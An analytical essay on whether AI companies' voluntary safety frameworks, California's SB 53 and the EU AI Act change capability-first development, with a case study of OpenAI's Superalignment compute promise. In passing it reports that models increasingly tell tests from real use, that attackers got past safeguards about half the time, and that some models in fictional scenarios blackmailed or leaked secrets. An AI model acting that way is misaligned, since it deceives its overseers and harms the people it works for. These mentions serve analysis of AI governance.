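# Whether Voluntary AI Safety Frameworks Reorder or Replace Capability-First Development

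## What safety frameworks promise and how they work

Most of the companies that build the strongest AI models have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all have one. These policies matter most when a company has a new model, stronger than anything it sells, that has done badly on a safety test. The company can release the model anyway, add protections and then release it, sell it only to customers it has checked, keep it for its own staff, or stop training until it understands the problem.

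The industry's default is capability-first development, in which companies train and release stronger models as soon as possible and anyone who wants a delay has to argue for it. A safety framework would reorder a company's priorities if the company gave safety more weight but still traded it against speed and revenue. It would replace the old priority if the company refused to build or release a stronger model until it had shown that the model was safe, even if that meant losing time and revenue. A framework's wording shows at what points a bad test result could affect development or release, and who would decide, but it cannot establish which of these changes has happened.

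### From training to release

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, goes through several stages before customers use it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The company then refines the model in post-training, much of which is reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for succeeding. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, so testing a model straight after pretraining can miss abilities that appear later.

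Internal deployment usually comes next, when the company's own staff and systems use the model, including to build later models. External deployment follows, sometimes to a small group first, and the company keeps monitoring and updating the model after release.

A framework can place a gate at any of these points, meaning a condition the company must meet before it goes further. Before pretraining there is no model to test, so the company would have to forecast the new model's abilities from those of earlier models. A gate during training can catch a danger early, but stopping there delays everything that depends on the run. A gate before internal deployment matters because a model can lead to harm before any customer uses it. A thief could steal its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or the model could act against its developer. By the time a model reaches a gate before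 release, the company has already paid for training, and each week of waiting costs it sales.

Companies' frameworks differ in whether they restrict development or only deployment, and a company that restricts only deployment remains free to continue training. Among the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared, mostly in their 2025 versions, those of OpenAI, Meta and the start-up Magic provided for halting development at the highest levels of danger. Naver, a Korean company, promised not to deploy a high-risk system. Amazon promised not to deploy a dangerous model publicly without suitable safeguards, and Microsoft promised further review and safeguards.

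### From a named danger to a decision

Most frameworks center on what Bengio and colleagues call an if-then commitment, in which the company takes defined measures if a model reaches a defined capability. The standard example is the ability to help build a biological weapon, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is detailed enough to show how the commitment works in that case.

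The company begins by naming the dangers. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously in harmful ways. A category like "biological weapons" is too broad to test, so the company also needs a threat model, which describes how the harm would come about. In a simple one, someone with basic training in biology and no expert to consult might get a chatbot to guide them through making a known pathogen.

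Next the company sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability that triggers extra requirements. OpenAI uses three tiers for these weapons. A Tier 1 model gives little advantage over a search engine, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, meaning help beyond what they could have had anyway. A Tier 3 model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, if connected to the right equipment, could complete the whole engineering or synthesis process without a human. For Tier 2, OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if the company compared each new model with the one before it, a long series of small improvements might never cross the threshold.

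Testing is the hardest part because nobody can let novices try to make a pathogen as an experiment. Companies instead use proxies, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed. OpenAI decides in advance what level of performance would suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. It says some of these tests can rule out a dangerous capability, but none can prove that the model has it. It therefore also considers other evidence, including human experts' attempts to draw out dangerous help, before making what it calls "a holistic judgment". OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound, because better tools and prompting may later reveal greater capability. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous ability.

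*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes three cases from that year in which companies responded to unclear test results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a new model for which testing could not rule out help with biological weapons, and each added stronger safeguards as a precaution. This is good evidence that frameworks can change behaviour, since the companies did not wait for proof of danger. All three still released their models, so the frameworks changed the terms of release but did not prevent it.

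The safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, vetting users, monitoring use in real time and protecting the weights from theft. None of them is complete. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could get past safeguards about half the time. The company must therefore estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Some companies do this in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the activity is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures reduce that risk.

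That promise depends mostly on the word "acceptable", which is not defined numerically. Aviation and nuclear power set explicit quantitative limits on risk, but AI frameworks typically do not. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to validate a developer's judgment before release.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles that a company should assign. These are, roughly, risk oversight (the board that supervises), risk ownership (the managers who answer for the risk), support and monitoring (the staff who help them track it), and assurance (the people who check independently that the process works). The separation is useful because a manager responsible for shipping a product is badly placed to be the only judge of its dangers. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes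 recommendations, and the company documents why it considers the risk acceptable.

A bad result on the biological test puts the model in a higher tier, which calls for safeguards. The company then judges whether those safeguards are enough, so the result does not stop a release by itself.

### How frameworks spread

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, first proposed policies of this kind, calling them "responsible scaling policies". Anthropic published one in September 2023 and has since changed its terms, including those on pausing. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers pledged to publish frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the number of signatories as 20.

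By November 2025, Bengio and colleagues had counted at least twelve companies with safety frameworks, more than half of which announced theirs that year. The twelve included Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as well as the chipmaker Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's G42. The frameworks have much in common, including tests, thresholds, security and safeguards, but companies define their risk tiers differently and test at different intervals.

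Lawmakers then built on what the companies were already doing. SB 53, California's frontier AI law of September 2025, includes a legislative finding that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter California bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS judged that the strictest proposals in the US states failed, while the ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

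### What "voluntary" still means

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in the AGORA archive, requires these developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, so these steps are no longer voluntary for them.

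Companies still largely decide what their frameworks contain. The law requires a developer to describe its thresholds but lets it choose them. A company may also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. A company that breaks its framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's attorney general can bring a case. For the smallest company in scope, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies the power to check.

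The law also covers internal deployment, which outsiders otherwise rarely see. A framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company, and the developer must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Developers can show compliance by following an optional code of practice. Signatories commit to maintaining a Safety and Security Framework, and more than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025, though not all of them build frontier models. The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since 2 August 2026, according to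 Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission began enforcement in late August by sending its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, security and outside evaluation. By late November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about recent safety incidents. The Commission can go as far as removing a model from the market, a much stronger sanction than California's fine. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter whose signatories object that the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

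Rules in the United States may change again soon. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier laws, and Illinois requires outside evaluation. California dropped a planned audit requirement from SB 53, and its September 2026 laws regulate auditors but don't require AI developers to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 18 November, California published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards. In Congress, a bipartisan draft from June would require published frameworks and an independent audit every six months, but also freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

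### One company, two documents

OpenAI now divides its promises between two documents. OpenAI (2026) says the Frontier Governance Framework addresses specific legal duties in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The table shows which matters the law fixes and which OpenAI still decides.

| Matter | What the law fixes | What OpenAI decides |
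|---|---|---|
| The framework | California: publish it, follow it, review it yearly | Most of the content, and when to change it |
| Dangers | California: catastrophic risks. EU code: also large-scale manipulation | Where each risk tier begins |
| Tests | California: publish a summary of risk assessments by the time of release | Which tests to run and how to weigh them |
| Release | California: review the assessments and safeguards as part of the decision | How much residual risk is acceptable |
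| Outside experts | California: disclose how far they took part. EU code: use them, with exceptions | In California, whether to use them at all |
| Incidents | California: report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | How to detect and investigate them |

In its legal document, OpenAI writes only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. This is looser than the EU code, which requires outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company cannot find suitable experts. However, this document is a summary of OpenAI's full EU framework, which may commit the company to more.

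The division also affects what happens after a bad test. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with unacceptable residual risk now has legal force in California, even though OpenAI defines "acceptable". Its commitment on training is less explicit. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development", but there is no separate rule on when training must stop. The Preparedness Framework does explicitly require OpenAI to halt development at the highest danger level until safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI has not designated that document as its framework under California law. A court might still read the two together, since OpenAI writes that together they describe its practices. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic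 risk, which would cover claims about either document. But if OpenAI openly dropped the rule on halting development, it would not clearly violate any part of SB 53.

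## How to tell a change of weights from a change of purpose

OpenAI could drop its rule on halting development without clearly breaking California's law, so the rule is weak evidence of what the company would do once a halt became expensive. Companies' past decisions are better evidence. But a two-month delay, for example, can come from quite different priorities, so it helps to decide beforehand what would count as a change of weights and what would count as a change of purpose.

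Under reordering, safety gets more weight, but managers still trade it against speed and revenue, so they can accept a given amount of risk if the commercial gain is large enough. A company that has replaced capability-first development may still want very powerful models and a great deal of money, but it can no longer accept more risk to get them sooner.

### When policy and work come apart

A company can also publish a framework and appoint a committee without changing how it works. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, called this gap between formal policy and actual work decoupling. They argued that organisations adopt the departments and procedures their society considers proper because these bring legitimacy and resources, whether or not they work. The procedures often conflict with efficient production. Close inspection would put that conflict on record, so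 managers keep goals vague, leave the work to professionals and make inspection a formality. In one of their examples, hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore their cure rates.

Decoupling does not require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan thought that the confidence people show in decoupled organisations is often sincere, and that committed staff work hard behind the scenes to make things run. The sincerity of a company's safety researchers is therefore poor evidence against decoupling.

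Organizational theorists expected decoupling, the gap between formal policy and actual practice, to be widest where outsiders struggle to judge the output. Customers can tell fairly quickly whether a model writes good code, but nobody has an established way to check a developer's judgment of how much risk remains after safeguards. If decoupling occurs in AI companies, it should therefore be in their safety work.

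The wording of the frameworks leaves room for superficial compliance. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and it was unclear who could veto a decision. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) notes that OpenAI's framework allows its chief executive to override safety recommendations. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that the high cost of pausing gives developers strong incentives to comply superficially.

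None of this shows that any company's policy is disconnected from its work. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and they note that practice may differ from what a company writes down. Practice could be better or worse than the document.

### Firms that never settle the argument

Decoupling assumes that an organisation has one real activity and a policy laid over it. In their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Richard Cyert and James March instead described a firm as a shifting coalition of groups that want different things and never fully agree. *Content and process* (2023), a review of research in this tradition, describes how managers keep such a firm working: they attend to one goal at a time, give different goals to different departments, and use spare resources to keep everyone reasonably content. Cyert and March called the result a "quasi-resolution" of conflict.

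All of these habits can look like a change of priorities. Managers turn to a goal when performance on it falls below what they find acceptable and move on when it recovers, so an observer who saw an AI company only in the month after a serious incident might conclude that it now put safety first. A separate safety department can pursue its own goals for years without affecting what the training teams build. A company with plenty of money can double its safety staff without taking anything from capability research, so its priorities become clear when money or chips run short.

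Attending to goals in turn can even resemble following a strict rule. The organisational researcher Henrich Greve, whom the review quotes, wrote that it lets managers treat goals as "constraints to be satisfied in some order of priority" instead of weighing them against each other. But the order may not last, and the review calls it a strong assumption that priorities stay stable and uncontested.

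A study of airlines by Vibha Gaba and Greve shows how safety can come first for a while in a firm whose purpose is unchanged. Airlines responded more strongly to safety problems when their profitability was low, even though replacing aircraft with poor safety records costs money. Gaba and Greve attribute this to managers who are missing both their profit and safety goals and start to fear for the firm's survival, since an accident could put it out of business. INSEAD Knowledge's *How airlines manage conflicts between profits and safety* puts the airlines' question as "how safe can we afford to be?" I would be careful about applying the result to AI, since a plane crash is much easier to trace to an airline than most harms are to a model.

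### A worked illustration

A simple model illustrates the exact difference between a weight and a gate. Its numbers do not estimate any company's risk.

Suppose a new AI model starts with 100 units of risk, and each week of safety work removes a little under a tenth of what remains. After *t* weeks the remaining risk is

R(t) = 100e^(−0.1t).

A company that trades safety against speed loses *c* for every week of delay and puts a weight *w* on each unit of risk. It chooses the delay that minimises

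ct + wR(t).

Another week is worth waiting as long as the risk it removes, multiplied by *w*, exceeds *c*. The two balance when c = 10we^(−0.1t), which gives

t* = 10 ln(10w/c).

The risk remaining at that point is 10*c*/*w*, so this company accepts more risk when delay costs more. If *c* is at least ten times *w*, it does not wait at all.

With c = 2 and w = 1, the company waits 16.1 weeks. If it doubles the weight on safety to 2, it waits 23.0 weeks. This reordering adds almost seven weeks of safety work. Suppose another company has a gate that forbids release until the remaining risk is 10 or less. Solving 100e^(−0.1t) = 10 also gives a wait of 23.0 weeks. An observer cannot tell from a single delay which company has the gate.

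A change of weights and a change of purpose become distinguishable when circumstances change. Suppose a rival releases a strong model and the weekly loss from delay rises from 2 to 5. Or suppose the loss stays at 2 but safety work proves half as effective, so risk falls by 5 per cent a week instead of 10.

| Situation | Company that trades, w = 2 | Company with a gate at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay costs 2 a week | 23.0 weeks, remaining risk 10 | 23.0 weeks, remaining risk 10 |
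| Delay costs 5 a week | 13.9 weeks, remaining risk 25 | 23.0 weeks, remaining risk 10 |
| Delay costs 2, safety work half as effective | 32.2 weeks, remaining risk 20 | 46.1 weeks, remaining risk 10 |

The last row matters because nobody knows in advance how hard a safety problem will be. When the work goes slowly, the trading company waits longer but accepts twice the risk. If safety work achieved nothing, the trading company would release immediately, while the gated company would never release.

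A gate keeps this property only if it stays fixed. Suppose the gated company, facing the higher cost of 5, loosens its requirement from 10 to 25. It now waits 13.9 weeks, as long as the company that trades. A gate that loosens when the cost rises therefore acts as a weight, whatever its name in the policy. A competitor clause, which ties a company's safety requirements to what rival developers do, can build this loosening into the policy in advance. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that standards could fall collectively. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) similarly criticizes voluntary commitments in general, because companies revise them unilaterally and, when one lab weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

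A company may revise its framework without retreating from it, for example because it learned that it had put a threshold in the wrong place. Stelling and colleagues say outsiders cannot easily distinguish adaptation from weakening unless companies publish their changes with reasons. A revision is also less suspicious when no model is awaiting approval than when it allows a finished model to be released.

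Promises about resources should be judged separately from promises to limit risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a formal model of how a lab might pace its research, compares a ceiling on risk, which must hold at every date until the work is complete, with floors that reserve computing power for safety. A floor sets how much computing power goes to safety work but does not limit the resulting risk. In one version, the extra computing power for safety comes entirely from what was used to serve customers, and capability research keeps its previous share.

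### Five questions

The illustration and the theory of firms suggest five questions to put to any case.

1. *Did safety change what the company trained or released, compared with its prior plan?* If it did, the policy was not decoupled from that decision. Answering requires knowing the plan, which is often the hardest part. When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported, nobody outside had seen the original date, a point that the critical blog post Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes at some length.

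2. *What did the change cost the company?* A cheap delay fits every orientation, including capability-first. Costs include lost sales, a lost lead over rivals, and staff or chips taken off other work. Companies' own estimates can point either way: OpenAI's finance chief said in September 2026 that slower releases would not undermine revenue growth, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings*. If that is right, slower releases are weaker evidence of a sacrifice.

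3. *Did the company write the rule before the case, or after an incident?* Managers who attend to goals in turn will produce new rules after an incident, when safety has their attention. A rule written during a case may also just describe what they had already decided. It becomes useful evidence the next time it applies.

4. *Did the rule hold when the cost rose?* In the illustration, only this kind of change, or an unexpectedly hard safety problem, separates the trading company from the gated one. A gate that has never delayed anything has not faced the question. It may be so loose that the company would have met it anyway.

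5. *Did capability work continue by another route?* A company can postpone pretraining while it improves an existing model with reinforcement learning, or withhold a model from customers while its own researchers use it to build the next one. It may have good reasons, and the work that continues may be less dangerous. But a pause that moves capability work elsewhere changes less than the announcement suggests.

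No single answer is enough to establish replacement. That requires evidence that a rule set in advance changed a decision, held even as the developer had to give up more to follow it, and covered the different routes to the same capability. Reordering is easier to show, since one change of plan that required a real sacrifice is good evidence of it. Decoupling is harder to show than reordering, because a policy that changed nothing in one case may not have applied to that case.

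The table sets out what an observer might see. Real companies can fall into different columns for different activities.

| Evidence | Decoupling | Reordering | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Reviews take place, but training plans and release dates stay the same. Managers make exceptions without recording them. | Safety findings delay or alter some models. Delays shorten, or thresholds loosen, when rivals advance or revenue is at stake. | A run or release stops until it meets a condition set beforehand. The condition stays put as the delay grows more expensive. |
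| Resources | The company announces a safety team or budget, but the promised staff and computing power do not arrive. | Safety receives more, often from growth or spare capacity. Capability research keeps most of its claim on new resources. | Capability teams give up staff and computing power while a gate is shut, and cannot spend them on another route to the same model. |
| Deployment | The company publishes safeguards that do little in the product, or that staff routinely bypass. | The model goes out later, to fewer customers or with stronger safeguards, once managers judge the remaining risk worth it. | The model stays out of use, inside the company as well as outside, wherever the evidence of safety falls short. |

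Evidence on resources is the scarcest, because companies rarely publish how they divide their computing power, and it is easy to misread. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes two kinds of pause that both stop capability research. One gives all computing power to serving customers and none to safety, which could raise revenue while the pause lasts. The other moves the freed research share to safety work.

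### Other reasons to hold a model back

Companies also delay models, or say they have, for reasons largely unrelated to danger. One is publicity, since a warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its power. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reported that both companies called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed for share offerings within the same fortnight. A company's call for a slowdown should count as very little evidence of a change of purpose until it affects the company's own training or releases.

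A company selling shares wants to show growth but must also disclose known risks, and it can cite safety to excuse an awkward timetable. According to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety when he ruled out a 2026 listing, though the company had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready. Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, found that Anthropic was still likely to list that year.

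Legal liability makes companies' disclosures harder to interpret. The securities lawyer John Coffee told the Hindustan Times that disclosures approved by regulators limit a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. So a company has a selfish reason to describe its dangers and precautions. But a false statement in a prospectus also creates legal risk, so a delay described there is more believable than one described in a blog post. The prospectus is better evidence that the delay happened than of why it happened.

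A shortage of chips can produce the same limited release as a safety concern. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) recounts that sceptics suspected a shortage when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, although the company said its motive was purely safety. One way to tell the two apart is to watch what ends the restriction. If access widens when new chips arrive and the safeguards have not changed, capacity was probably the constraint.

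A delay is harder to interpret when the product wasn't ready. A model that ignores its instructions may be dangerous, but it is also a bad product, so a capability-first company would hold it back too. It helps to know whether the model already met the company's usual commercial standard and what staff worked on during the delay. Holding back a model that customers would have bought, in order to improve protection against misuse, is much stronger evidence of a change of purpose than holding back one that kept damaging their files.

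The same overlap affects safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used the title word to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. They combined twelve capability tests into one score for each chat model, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed it. Two benchmarks of "alignment" with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 79 and 62 per cent with the capability score. The capability tests correlated with each other at about 68 per cent on average. A company could therefore improve its results on these "safety" benchmarks just by training a more capable model, which it already wanted to do.

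Later results are less uniform. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models acting as agents are inclined to behave dangerously, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability, as measured by Arena rating. Ren and colleagues had examined the same rating as a measure of alignment. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual circumstances, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly worse on harm.

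In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that whether a safety test tracks general capability can depend on how it is scored. In R-Judge, a model sorts records of agents' behaviour into safe and unsafe. Accuracy averaged over both kinds of record correlated at 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but the ability to recognise safe records correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested only nine models. On another test, of whether models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios, more knowledgeable models tended to do worse.

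So each safety score now has to be checked individually to see whether it mostly measures capability. To judge a company's priorities, it is often more useful to ask whether its safety work made the product worse in some way, for example by making it refuse legitimate requests or respond more slowly. Product improvement alone would not explain why a company accepts such losses.

### A gate that pays for itself

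Even with all of these ruled out, a company might keep a real gate because it expects to profit from it. Customers may insist on it, or managers may fear that an accident would ruin the business. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic's actions make economic sense and that the unusual part is how the company justifies them.

Rivalry can also give firms a reason to keep to a safety threshold. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models profit-seeking firms that can either race or pace themselves along such a threshold. Under some conditions they keep to it, because a firm that secretly speeds up might start a race once its rival finds out. But mutual racing is always a possible outcome too, and the longer cheating goes unnoticed, the bigger the lead it brings. The pursuit of profit can therefore keep firms to the threshold, but this depends partly on how well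 they can see what their rivals are doing.

I think this objection is right about motives, and it limits what the five questions can establish. They test conduct, so a company can pass them even if its gate is good for business. The worked illustration shows this limit. Suppose the trading company with w = 2 would also lose 50 from departing customers if it released a model with more than 10 units of risk. When delay costs 5 a week, waiting the full 23.0 weeks is 15.8 worse for the company than waiting its preferred 13.9 weeks. That is less than 50, so it keeps the gate. At 10 a week the difference is 80.9, so it breaks the gate.

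A company that has only given safety more weight looks exactly like one that has replaced its old priority, until keeping a safety rule becomes too costly. A rule the company has kept is therefore evidence of replacement only up to the highest cost the company has accepted to keep it. The most informative cases are those in which breaking the rule would clearly have been profitable, even after counting angry customers, lawsuits and the reaction of rivals.

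## OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power for alignment, 2023 to 2024

A chip running a safety experiment cannot also train a new model or serve paying customers, so a promise of computing power costs more to keep as chips become more profitable. OpenAI made such a promise on 5 July 2023, five months before it published its first safety framework. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and OpenAI was setting up a Superalignment team to work on it for systems much more intelligent than humans. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team.

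OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), states the promise twice, in different terms. At the top, OpenAI says it is starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it says the 20 per cent will go "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". In the later passage, OpenAI calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but expects many teams to contribute.

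Most readers would take the opening to mean that the team would get the computing power. Under the longer version, OpenAI could also count other teams' work on superintelligence. Counting safety work on current products like ChatGPT would be hard to justify, because OpenAI described that as existing work that the new team would add to.

### What "secured to date" leaves out

Leike wrote at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). It was a large amount in July 2023, but the promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, and the company was growing very fast. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Its share had been smaller a year earlier, and the world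 total was also growing.

This example uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. Suppose a company has secured 100 units of computing work and promises 20 of them to safety over four years. It uses 50 units in the first year and doubles its use each year after. The percentages are shares of the company's total use.

| Year | Total use | Promise spread evenly | Promise kept mostly at the end | A fifth of everything |
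|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 (10%) | 1 (2%) | 10 |
| 2 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 1 (1%) | 20 |
| 3 | 200 | 5 (2.5%) | 1 (0.5%) | 40 |
| 4 | 400 | 5 (1.25%) | 17 (4.25%) | 80 |
| All four | 750 | 20 (2.7%) | 20 (2.7%) | 150 |

The company can keep its promise with 20 units, or 2.7 per cent of the computing power it uses over the period. Someone who remembered only "20 per cent" would expect 150 units. Waiting also makes the promise easier to keep, since 17 units in the fourth year are a smaller share of that year's computing power than 5 units are in the first.

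OpenAI's four-year period runs until July 2027, so it could still keep the promise as worded. There was also a reasonable argument for using the compute late, because OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one before using "vast amounts of compute" to scale up the work. A team with that plan might need little compute at first, but it would presumably expect to get the compute it requested.

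### Refused requests

The most detailed account of what the team received is a Fortune report based on anonymous sources, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work all told Fortune that the team never got anything close to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

OpenAI set budgets for computing power every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. Kahn's sources said that the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. One source said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of it in the fourth. The team published a paper in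 December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but this source said the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

Five sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then took him back after a staff revolt. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work. According to the sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence to win it computing power, which would mean the promise depended on his standing in the company. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start, in which case OpenAI never really began to carry out the promise.

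Kahn's sources said they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back vested equity from former staff who criticised it, though Altman said the company had never done so and would change the terms. OODA Loop summarises another press report in which an anonymous team member also described refused requests, but this adds little because the same person may have spoken to Kahn.

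Leike and another former employee, William Saunders, made less specific complaints under their own names. Leike resigned on Tuesday 14 May 2024, right after Sutskever announced his own departure (Fortune, 2024). That Friday, Leike explained why in a series of posts. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about "core priorities" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" (CNN, 2024). He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever may have left for different reasons.

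William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told a Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful" (Saunders, 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). The statements from named people therefore support the claim that the team was short of computing power. The claims about the size of the shortfall and the refusal of particular requests come from the anonymous accounts.

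OpenAI dissolved the team the same week. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the team's work would become part of broader research efforts, and Kahn reported that the company was reassigning the roughly 25 remaining members.

### How the promise changed

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman's first public answer to Leike, as quoted by TheBlaze, was "he's right we have a lot more to do". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then posted a longer reply favouring rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on how to make future models safe. A reasonable person could side with them in this disagreement about how to do safety research, but they did not say in the reply what had happened to the computing power.

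In July 2024, five senators asked OpenAI, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, what steps it was taking to dedicate 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety research and, if it was not doing so, what the actual percentage was. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. In a post on 1 August, reproduced by NDTV, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20 per cent "to safety efforts across the entire company".

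Altman presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, but the terms were different. The original promise had separated work on ChatGPT's everyday safety from superintelligence alignment, whereas now that work could count towards the 20 per cent. Altman also left out the words "secured to date", which would make the promise larger if taken literally. Neither Altman nor Kwon gave a figure for what OpenAI had spent.

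OpenAI never promised all of the computing power to one team, so other teams could in principle have used the missing share on the same problem. This seems unlikely, because OpenAI would have had to give most of it to other groups while refusing requests from its "chief basic research bet." Only OpenAI's records could confirm how the computing power was used.

### Whether the work stopped or moved

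Dissolving a team does not necessarily end its work, and safety researchers may have more influence after joining the training teams than they had in a separate department. Evidence that the work has moved would include the same people still studying the same questions, and someone able to get them computing power.

Many of OpenAI's safety researchers left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that August that the number of staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, had fallen from about 30 to about 16. This is one critic's estimate, but Fortune also listed eight researchers who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman.

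OpenAI disbanded a second group, AGI Readiness, later in 2024. Rosie Campbell, who had worked there, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to NeuronFeed, Campbell said OpenAI had been "very research-focused" at first and over time became more like a product company. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI, but the verdict is weak evidence of whether Campbell described the culture accurately.

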